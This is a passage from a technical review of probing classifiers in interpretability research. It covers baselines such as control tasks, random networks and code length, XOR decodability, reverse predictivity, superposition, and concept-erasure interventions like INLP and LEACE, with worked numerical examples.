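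Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights, while the online code took 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random ones. The two codes usually agree, but there are exceptions. When the probe had to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter with trained weights (55 against 65).

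A short code rules out the possibility that the probe was accurate only because it was large or was trained on a lot of data. It shows that the activations have a simple relation to the label, but this relation could come from something other than a representation of the label.

### Whether probes just read the neighbouring words

An activation could make grammar easy for a probe to learn just by recording which words are nearby. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small networks to identify a word's neighbours from that word's activation alone, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282. The networks identified the next word 62.3% of the time from BERT's third layer, and the previous word 51.2% of the time from its second layer. Their best accuracy was 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. From BERT's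 input layer, accuracy for all these neighbours was between 6% and 12%.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the *context-only hypothesis*, that a probe uses nothing but the identity of nearby words. They argue that the usual baselines cannot rule it out, though they did not show that it is true of any published probe. Control labels test only memorisation, and the input layer contains little information about neighbouring words. An untrained network does mix in this information, but a trained one could beat it just by preserving the information more accurately. The hypothesis would also explain why probes read parts of speech best from early layers and sentence structure best from middle ones, because immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from early layers and more distant words from middle layers.

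When Kunz and Kuhlmann probed for the type of grammatical relation between two words, BERT's input layer beat its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer did better only with more. One might expect the opposite, since a trained layer's ready-made representation of grammar should be quick to find. Early learning also depended on the size of the vectors. Joining each of ELMo's input vectors to a copy of itself adds no information, but it put the input layer ahead of the first trained layer with up to 2,048 examples. These results are also a reason for caution about description length, because it too rewards fast learning.

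A more direct test is to train a probe on the neighbouring words themselves, for example as fixed word vectors, and check whether a probe trained on the activations does better. Garg's spelling baseline for place names is a test of this kind.

### Reading the exclusive-or of unrelated features

Even a probe that passes such checks may be detecting something that has no purpose in the network. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is present. A linear probe cannot compute it from the two features alone, as in the earlier example with a and b, so some part of the network has to combine them first. We would expect a language model to combine them only when the result is useful.

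Marks tested this expectation in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (LessWrong, 2024). Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about where cities are, half of which contained "not". Linear probes on a middle layer of Llama-2-13B predicted almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, "Alice" at the start or "not" in the text. The model has no obvious use for this information.

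The right baseline for an XOR probe is 75%, because a probe that answers yes whenever either feature is present is correct in three of the four possible cases. One commenter who tried to repeat the finding with a different model and product reviews got above 90% on each feature but no more than 75% on their XOR. Others, testing the small model Pythia-70m, beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Commenters also found a flaw in the original data split. With about 3,000 balanced statements, a word that appeared mostly in true statements in the training set had to appear mostly in false ones in the test set, which pushed some scores below 50%. Because this flaw lowers scores, it doesn't explain near-perfect ones.

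Marks and the commenters considered several explanations. When Marks shuffled Llama's weights, a probe could still read each feature but could no longer beat 75% on the XOR. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" therefore passes the random-network check, which is evidence against the explanation that the combination arises by accident in any large network. Models might instead compute many combinations early on in case a later layer needs them. XORs with "not" may be useful in general, since negation reverses the truth of a statement. Marks leaned towards the explanation that the probe adds up many features that the model needs, each slightly correlated with the combination.

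Interference between features could also be enough. If a and b are 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

A probe that can read a and b needs only some trace of ab to recover their XOR. Suppose the activation shifts by a small amount δ along a separate direction when both features are present, perhaps because the same parts of the network handle both. The probe can recover the XOR by giving that shift a weight of −2/δ (−20 when δ = 0.1), if the shift is large enough relative to the noise. This can work even if the network doesn't compute the XOR for any purpose or use it afterwards.

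The finding also means that a probe for feature a can fail on new data. If every training example lacks feature b, then a and a XOR b have the same value throughout, and the probe may learn a mixture of both. The two have opposite values whenever b is present. Probes often work better on new data than this suggests, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a possible reason, based on a small artificial network. A linear probe can read both quantities in that network, but the largest coefficient it needs is about 13 for the XOR and 4 for the basic feature. A penalty on large weights would therefore favour the basic feature.

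Language models do not make every combination linearly readable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compared linear probes with probes that can multiply two readings of the activation. On a task about agreement between tokens, the multiplying probes' AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 points higher (on a scale of 100) across Pythia models of several sizes. So if a combination is linearly decodable, that is some evidence that the network computed it, but not that the network uses the result, which may be a by-product of computing something else.

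### Predicting activations from features

Decoding scores for different properties also have no common scale. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a linear probe can identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. These scores do not show that the activations depend more on the speaker than on the speech sound. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reverse the regression with an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activations from a list of features.

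Researchers can fit a ridge regression that predicts the activations from all the features, and measure the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They then leave out one set of features, refit and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. This separates the contributions of correlated features. Suppose an activation encodes only which word is present. An ordinary probe could still decode the part of speech, since many words have only one. But leaving out part of speech would not make the activations harder to predict, as long as the regression still included the word.

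Shen and colleagues studied the text model BERT and three versions of wav2vec2: the original, one trained further to transcribe speech and one trained further to identify speakers. They used audiobook recordings and their transcripts. The features for the speech models included acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the probability of each speech sound, and the speaker's identity. The features for both kinds of model included syntax (part of speech, grammatical role and position in the sentence's structure) and a fixed vector for each word.

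In the original and transcription models, acoustics and speech sounds each contributed more than the speaker's identity, even though the speaker was easy to decode. In the top four layers of the speaker-identification model, the speaker's identity accounted for almost all the variation. Leaving it out raised the unexplained variance to nearly 1, while leaving out acoustics or speech sounds hardly changed it. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from these layers well above the baseline, even though they accounted for a negligible share of the variation.

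Syntax contributed in both BERT and the speech models even when the regression included the word vectors, though the word vectors contributed more. This counts against the explanation that probes decode syntax only because they recognise words. It does not rule out the context-only hypothesis, because the word vectors describe only the current word, and syntax labels also carry information about neighbouring words.

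The size of a feature set's contribution also depends on how many numbers represent it. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the vectors kept on average 57% of their contribution. With ten numbers, they kept 29%. It is therefore safer to compare the same features across models than to rank different features within one model. The method also misses non-linear relations and features that nobody included. Like ordinary probing, it is observational, so even if a feature explains a large share of the variance, this does not show that the network uses it.

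### The smallest set of checks

A probe report should give three comparison scores beside its main result, all from the same kind of probe and the same data split. The first is accuracy on control labels that repeat in the way the real labels do, because the probe may have memorised words, names or positions. The second is accuracy from the input alone, including the neighbouring words, because the information may already be as easy to read from the text as from the network. The third is accuracy on an untrained copy of the network, because the architecture alone may explain the result. These checks take little extra work, since they mostly reuse the same data and code.

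Each score should be reported with its spread over several random seeds. In Voita and Titov's experiments, probes on ELMo's first and second layers scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. A report that ranks layers with such close accuracies should also give the online code length, which separated these two layers consistently. Comparing the importance of different properties requires an encoding probe or something similar, and a claim that the network uses a property requires an intervention.

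## Tests on systems whose true variables are known

Even if a probe beats its control task and also beats probes trained on the input alone and on an untrained copy of the network, we may not know how the network arranges the information. Barez and colleagues treat the success of linear probes as evidence that networks store at least some concepts as directions. Researchers can check this inference in systems where they know the variables behind every input, usually because they generated the data themselves. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that linear probes can succeed on networks that have learned nothing. Even when activations store every feature as a direction, linear probes can fail, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows.

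### Why random features are enough for a probe

A random feature is a function of the input whose parameters are random and untrained, such as cos(w·x + b) with random w and b. A network with random weights computes many such features. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of features, and a weighted sum of cosines with many frequencies can form almost any smooth curve. So with enough random features, some linear probe can read almost any variable that changes smoothly with the input.

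Kutluozen and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a variable z equals a weighted average over all the random features that someone could draw:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for the random settings, ψ_ω(x) is the value of the resulting feature on input x, and β(ω) is its weight. If we draw d features at random and give each one the probe weight β(ω)/d, the probe's output is an average over a random sample and estimates z(x). Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest absolute value a feature can have and R² is the average of β(ω)². With K = 1 and R = 2, the expected squared error for a thousand features is at most 0.004. A variable that changes abruptly needs larger weights, and therefore more features to reach the same error.

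This argument does not depend on training. But the proof shows only that good weights exist, and a probe may not find them from a limited number of examples. The proof also does not establish whether the several hundred or several thousand dimensions of a real network are enough for a given label. The random-network baseline measures this.

### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stricter standard than decodability. In their *linear world model*, the activations consist mostly of the variables in question:

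h = Wz̃ + μ + ε

Here h is the activation, z̃ contains the true variables, transformed to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, and μ is the average activation. W gives each variable an encoding direction, and ε is the rest of the activation, which is uncorrelated with the variables. The variance of ε must be at most σ² times the variance that the variables contribute, for some small σ². Decodability only requires that a probe can recover each variable, even if that variable accounts for very little of the activation.

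Three tests measure how close a network comes to this standard. The *reverse predictivity* test predicts the activations from the true variables, as the encoding probe in the previous section does. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that this regression explains. It equals 1/(1 + σ²) when ε is as large as the definition allows. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, where two are the true variables and the other 98 are unrelated to them. A probe recovers both variables exactly, so the ordinary, forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02.

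The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers often judge an image-recognition network by how well its activations predict the responses of neurons. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also predicted the activations of the network's units from the neurons' responses. Predictions between two monkeys' brains were equally accurate in both directions, but predictions between networks and brains were not.

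*Spectral concentration* measures how well the true variables linearly explain the strongest principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. For twelve variables, a researcher takes the twelve strongest components, rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each component's variance that the variables explain. In the *transfer test*, the researcher trains a probe under one condition, such as one visual style, and tests it under another.

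A linear world model must score close to 1 on the first two tests and lose little in transfer, though a network can do this without having one. This standard is stricter than what many people mean by a linear representation. In the example with 100 coordinates, the network falls far short of it even though each variable has its own coordinate. A network that represents thousands of things will usually have a low reverse R² for any two of them.

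### A simulation with two variables

To try out the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions. A two-layer network then turned the 256 values into an activation of adjustable width. They trained this network, together with a linear readout, to recover the two variables. Only some runs used weight decay, which penalizes large weights. An untrained network of the same shape served as the baseline.

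At widths of about 100 or more, a probe could recover both variables almost perfectly, even from the untrained network. At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 for the trained networks, with or without weight decay. The reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained network.

Weight decay probably matters because the readout needs large weights to recover a variable from a direction in which the activations vary little. Penalising those weights therefore favours networks that put the variables in the directions of greatest variance. With weight decay, two directions held 99.6% of the variance, and the activations lay on a plane. In the untrained network, they lay on a saddle-shaped surface, and the probe's output did not reflect the curvature.

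The other two tests were less decisive at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for the untrained network and close to 1 for the trained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues replaced the test of transfer between styles with one in which they trained probes on the inner part of the square and tested them on the outer part. The untrained network did worse than the trained ones at small and moderate widths, but almost as well at large ones.

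### Cartoon scenes, plain objects and photographs

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained on unlabeled images. They wrote a program that draws four people and two animals in either an underwater or a Wild West style, with the same variables controlling both. They generated 10,000 images in each style and probed for the twelve coordinates of the figures' positions.

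| Measure | DINOv3 | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within a style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The correlations between predicted and true positions come from activations averaged over all parts of the image. The other rows use the model's single summary vector.

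The untrained network's forward R² doubled when Kutluozen and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the probe's penalty on large weights. Activations vary much less in untrained networks than in trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty restricts it more. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore exaggerate the effect of training unless the researcher tunes the penalty separately for each network. Some of the gap between the trained and untrained networks remained after tuning, especially for the animals, which are small.

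The reverse R² of 0.18 is easier to judge against its maximum. Twelve variables can account for at most twelve dimensions of variance, so the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the twelve strongest components. In the underwater scenes, this share was 0.61 and the reverse R² was 0.21, or 35% of the maximum. Averaged over both styles, DINOv3 reached 31% of the maximum and its untrained copy reached 4%. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies between a random feature map and a linear world model.

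A further control in the paper makes the comparison with the untrained copy less impressive. On the raw pixels of the same scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, the forward R² was 0.995 and the reverse R² was 0.17, or 42% of the maximum. A linear probe reads the positions better from the pixels than from DINOv3, and the positions account for about as much of the variance in both. Training clearly changed what a probe can read from the network's output, but it did not make the positions easier to read there than in the pixels.

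The results of the transfer test are also mixed. Kutluozen and colleagues regard it as the strongest sign of learned structure, because DINOv3's lead in correlation over its untrained copy was as large across styles (0.42) as within one (0.41). But errors of scale don't affect correlation. When they rescaled the predictions from the summary vector to fit the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.02 or less for untrained copies. Some other models did little or no better on the test than their untrained copies. The correlation across styles was 0.34 for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and 0.31 for its untrained copy. For ResNet-50 it was 0.27 with training and 0.46 without.

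On standard benchmarks, which show single objects on plain backgrounds, training often lowered the reverse R². For simple shapes in the dSprites collection, DINOv3 had a higher forward R² than its untrained copy (0.42 against 0.16) but a lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). In such images, position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. An untrained network that changes its input little will preserve that variation and get a high reverse R² without having learned anything. The reverse R² also depends on how the variables are coded as numbers. On the 3D Shapes benchmark, DINOv3's was 0.56 below its untrained copy's under one coding and 0.08 above it under another.

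The results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, were closer to those on the cartoon scenes. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the maximum reverse R², while their untrained copies reached 7% to 11%.

Kutluozen and colleagues warn that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also give low scores to a faithful encoding on a curve. Suppose a network's activations contain only the day of the week, with the seven days evenly spaced around a circle. If we number the days from 1 to 7 and predict the activations from that number, the reverse R² is only 0.33. Both tests also give little weight to features that are rarely active or vary little, but such features may still have a large effect on the output because a later layer can amplify a small signal.

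DINOv3's training does not favour any particular set of variables, so we should not expect the model to have a linear world model of the twelve positions. Of the three DINOv3 models tested, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), perhaps because it represents more besides the positions.

### Why probes fail on new combinations of features

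Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes on features in superposition. They generated vectors z of feature values in which at most k features were active at a time, and each active feature had a random value between 0 and 1. They multiplied z by a fixed random matrix A to get an activation h = Az with fewer dimensions than features, so the encoding is linear by construction. One setting had 100 features, 10 of them active at a time, in 47 dimensions.

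The probe was trained to classify whether feature 1 was above 0.5. In training, whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test, they came from the second half. The features in the second half had all appeared in training, but never while feature 1 was active.

The smallest case in the paper, with three features in two dimensions, shows why this is difficult. Take the encoding directions

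a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

and suppose that the training data contain features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe with w = (0.5, 0.29) and b = −0.5 then has the score

w·h + b = z₁ − 0.5z₃ − 0.5

In training, feature 3 is absent whenever feature 1 is active, so the score is z₁ − 0.5 and the probe is always right. When features 2 and 3 are active, the score is negative, which is also right. But if z₁ = 0.6 and z₃ = 0.8 in the test, the score is −0.3, and the probe misses a positive example. Over all values of z₁ and z₃, the probe classifies 75% of the new combinations correctly, and its errors are all positive examples that it classifies as negative.

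No other linear probe can be right on all the pairs. Its output would have to be unaffected by features 2 and 3, so w would have to be at right angles to both a₂ and a₃. This is impossible in a plane because a₂ and a₃ point along different lines. A non-linear decoder given the three directions can solve the problem. Each pair of features produces activations in its own sector of the plane, so the decoder can identify the active pair from the sector and then solve two equations for the two values. Garg and colleagues measured this difference between linear representation and linear accessibility in numbers of dimensions.

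Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the linear probe with several non-linear methods, each followed by a logistic classifier. One of these, *sparse coding*, uses a list of encoding directions, called a dictionary, and searches separately for each activation for a small set of active features that would reproduce it. They supplied the true dictionary in one version, to see how well the method could do, and learned it from the activations in another. They also tested *sparse autoencoders*, a popular interpretability tool, which learn a dictionary but compute the feature values in a single pass through a small network.

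In experiments with up to 500 features, the linear probe classified 83% of new combinations correctly, compared with 92% for sparse coding with a learned dictionary and about 97% for sparse coding with the true dictionary. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training examples, the learned dictionary reached 88% and the linear probe 68%. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. Replacing an autoencoder's single pass with a full search over the same dictionary barely helped, so the main fault was that the dictionary's directions were wrong.

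With thousands of features, sparse coding could not learn a good dictionary either, and its accuracy on new combinations fell below the linear probe's. At 10,000 features, the average correlation between its recovered values and the true ones was about 0.3. Using the true dictionary still gave an accuracy of about 97%, so the information was still present, but researchers studying a real network do not have that dictionary.

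Linear regression did even worse at recovering all 10,000 features, with an average correlation below 0.1, but its estimate of feature 1 had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new combinations. Similarly, in the three-feature example, the score still rises with z₁, but feature 3 pushes it below the cut-off. A probe may therefore rank new combinations fairly well and still misclassify many of them.

### How far the results carry over to language models

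A probe can therefore be accurate when the network does not represent the variable linearly, or inaccurate when it does. These experiments do not show how often either happens in language models.

Random features seem to explain only part of what probes find in language models. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers added vectors to a model's activations and trained probes to find where they had been added. In a model with 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy was 18.3% when the model was untrained and 76.9% after it had trained on 8.4 billion tokens of text. With vectors twice as strong, accuracy on the untrained model was 30.5%. The effect of random features may be much larger when there are few distinct inputs. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) that their small language model has 768 dimensions but only 256 possible two-token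 openings, so a linear probe can read any property of those openings even from a random layer.

Cagnetta and Acevedo also found a gap between forward and reverse scores in this model, which they trained on an artificial language. A program starts from one hidden symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a pair, until it has a sequence of 32 tokens. The hidden symbols and tokens form a tree of 63 variables, all known to the researchers. Their regression gives each value of a variable its own vector, so curved encodings do not lower the reverse score. In the first layer, the 63 variables together explained at least 98% of the activations' variance. In the third layer, as much as 40% remained unexplained at some positions. A probe could read one of the hidden variables there almost perfectly, even where that variable explained less than 10% of the variance. Much of the remaining variance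 came from other variables in the tree, which fits the view that a low reverse score often means the network represents many things at once.

The evidence on superposition in real language models is less direct. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated concept directions from language models' activations and measured the angles between them. The models made more errors on multi-step questions and in recalling facts in different languages when the directions of the concepts they had to combine were close together. This is what we would expect if overlapping features interfere. But the study measured the models' answers, and a linear probe on the same activations could fail on different combinations of concepts.

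Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on language models with eight text-classification tasks. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. The held-out text was of the same kind as the training text, so these scores do not measure whether the probe would fail on new combinations of concepts. No public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts from training.

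Language models might also arrange information more linearly than vision models. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear probes to architectural constraints. But DINOv3 is a transformer, like most language models, and its reverse R² was low, so a transformer architecture alone does not guarantee a linear world model.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose tests that need no changes for language models, but a researcher must first specify the true variables. They suggest starting with published probes for places, dates and the positions of pieces in board games. They also predict that when a network scores poorly on the tests, editing its activations along a probed direction will work on familiar inputs but less well on new combinations and new kinds of data. They have not yet tested this prediction.

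## Experiments that remove or change the probed direction

A probe can decode a property that the network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000. Tense never varied, so it could not help the network choose between answers. They trained a comparison network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

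Small non-linear probes predicted each property about equally well whether or not it varied in the network's training data. For a network that averaged its activations over the sentence, probe accuracy on tense (where guessing gives 50%) was 82.8% when the network was trained on the past tense alone and 82.9% when it was trained on mixed tenses. Across four network designs and three properties, accuracy was at most 2.6 percentage points lower when the property did not vary in training.

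Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already carried it from earlier training on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense dropped to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not the training pairs had varied in tense.

In an artificial version of the task, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Half the strings, chosen at random, also contained a *c* further along. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe detected whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues then penalised the network whenever a second classifier detected the *c*, but a new probe still detected it with at least 94% accuracy.

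A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the network doesn't need the label. But these experiments don't show that the networks didn't use tense, since nobody changed the tense information in the activations to see whether the answers changed.

### Removing what a probe can read

The simplest intervention removes a label from the activations. To remove the direction given by a probe's weights w, we subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

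h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

In the first example of a probe, h = (1.2, 0.4) and w = (2, −1), so w·h = 2 and w·w = 5. The formula subtracts 0.4 × (2, −1), which leaves h′ = (0.4, 0.8) and makes w·h′ = 0. Because w·h′ is 0 for every activation, the probe's score always equals its bias, whatever the label.

One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find another direction that predicts the label. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the process in *Null It Out*, using a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They fit a linear probe, project the activations onto its nullspace (the directions that don't affect its output), and fit a new probe to the result, continuing until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. When the label has many classes, each round can remove up to one direction per class.

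"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word vectors. Each round of INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a label and then removes the direction it uses. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. INLP therefore prevents only linear probes from recovering the label. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so they may still be able to use it.

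### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer and passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that chooses a word. Any large edit might harm the predictions, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. Without edits, BERT's accuracy was 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

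| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
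| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's activations hurt its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is evidence that BERT uses that information. A probe could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy about 25 points above that of always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt the predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished processing phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

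The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 dimensions destroys nearly all the information. In a second version of the test, BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it does in training. Its accuracy was 4.7% whether the test removed grammatical relations or, as a control, random directions.

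The damage also varied by type of word. With the word hidden, removing information about the twelve-class parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final".

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, which they measured by the drop in word accuracy after removing the property's directions. This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties. Ranking the properties by this drop also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. If we instead measure importance by how much the drop exceeds the drop from removing random directions, its rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.6. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence that a property can be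 highly decodable and unimportant at the same layer.

A later replication cast doubt on part of the result. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of three properties. For the 45 parts of speech, word accuracy was 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after random removal. Their INLP runs needed 765 directions for this property, compared with 585 in the original study.

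### Exact linear erasure

INLP has to remove so many directions partly because it subtracts along the probe's weights, which can differ from the direction in which the network stores the label. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a single edit. The edit is based on a theorem that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. The theorem holds for every convex loss, including the logistic regression loss.

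One direction of the proof shows that if the classes have the same mean activation, a linear probe does no better than a constant guess at its average score. The probe's average score on a class is w·m + b, where m is the class's mean activation, so classes with the same mean have the same average score, whatever the weights are. Because the loss is convex, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss.

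Many edits would make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out whatever correlates with the label, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

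Here μ is the average activation, δ is the difference between the class means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the weight vector of linear discriminant analysis. LEACE therefore uses the probe's weights to estimate the label and subtracts that estimate along the difference of means. In the earlier example with h = z(1, 0) + n(1, 1), this leaves (n, n), so the signal z is removed and the disturbance n is preserved.

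To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Mean projection, a simpler method, removes the differences between class means without LEACE's rescaling. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

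With these smaller edits, amnesic probing gives clearer and more modest results. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to remove the 45 parts of speech, BERT's word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. Removing grammatical relations lowered it only to 86.8%. BERT uses this information, but most of the collapse under INLP must have come from destroying other information. They also appended the correct labels to the edited activations and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties after LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations after INLP.

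Small edits also make it possible to erase a label at every layer. *LEACE* works through the layers in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. Erasing parts of speech throughout Meta's LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so researchers using only that method would have greatly overestimated the importance of parts of speech.

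LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, erasing that information with LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to guess by frequency, so some of the damage probably has another cause.

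### What removal experiments can miss

LEACE's guarantee concerns average loss over a whole dataset. Suppose that after the edit some direction gives four positive examples the scores 1, 1, 1 and −3, and every negative example a score of 0. Both classes average 0, as the theorem requires, but a random positive example still outscores a random negative one three times in four, an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class means don't rule out this kind of ranking. It also distinguishes erasing a label overall from erasing it within each class of a task. If a feature is higher for women among nurses and lower for women among surgeons, the differences can cancel in the overall averages while gender remains easy to read within each profession.

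Removing a probed direction can also remove correlated properties. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe may give weight to a correlated property even if the label's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that maximize the gap between the classes. These may use a correlated feature because it can widen the gap for the examples closest to the boundary. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains long enough.

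Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation encodes profession and the second encodes gender, and that a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first coordinate alone. Two people have the activations (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), so the classifier assigns them the same profession. A gender probe trained on correlated data might have the weights (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction moves the two activations to (−0.16, 0.08) and (0.64, −0.32), and the classifier now assigns them different professions. Its predictions did not depend on gender before the edit, but a researcher who saw only the drop in accuracy would conclude that they did.

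LEACE avoids the slanted projection in simple cases like this one, but erasing information about truth can still change the information about a correlated property such as length. If the output then changes, either the loss of truth information or the change in length information could be the cause. Restoring the correct labels helps to show which, though Elazar and colleagues point out that a retrained network may use the labels to make up for other losses.

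When removing information has no effect, the network may have another copy of it. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (twelve classes) from single layers of BERT and trained new probes on the later layers. After removal from any of the first seven layers, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than probes on the unedited network. Later layers must have rebuilt the information in linear form, perhaps from non-linear traces that INLP had not removed. Erasing the information at every layer prevents the network from using a rebuilt linear copy, but it can still use a non-linear copy.

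Finally, an edit may produce an activation that no real input would produce. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", the subject has to be singular or plural. An activation without grammatical number corresponds to no English sentence, and BERT never processed one in training. If its predictions get worse, the cause may be the unfamiliar activation and not the missing information.

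### How reliable the edits are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well edits do what researchers intend. They tested BERT on sentences like the one about the boy and the keys, with the verb hidden. The edits were meant to change or remove the number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). To check the result, they trained separate *validation probes* for both properties on different sentences, chosen so that the two were independent.

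*Completeness* measures how thoroughly an edit changes its target. If the edit is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, completeness is p, the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" after the edit. If the edit is meant to remove information about grammatical number, the probe should give "singular" and "plural" a probability of one half each, and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. If p = 0.9 after such a removal, completeness is 0.2.

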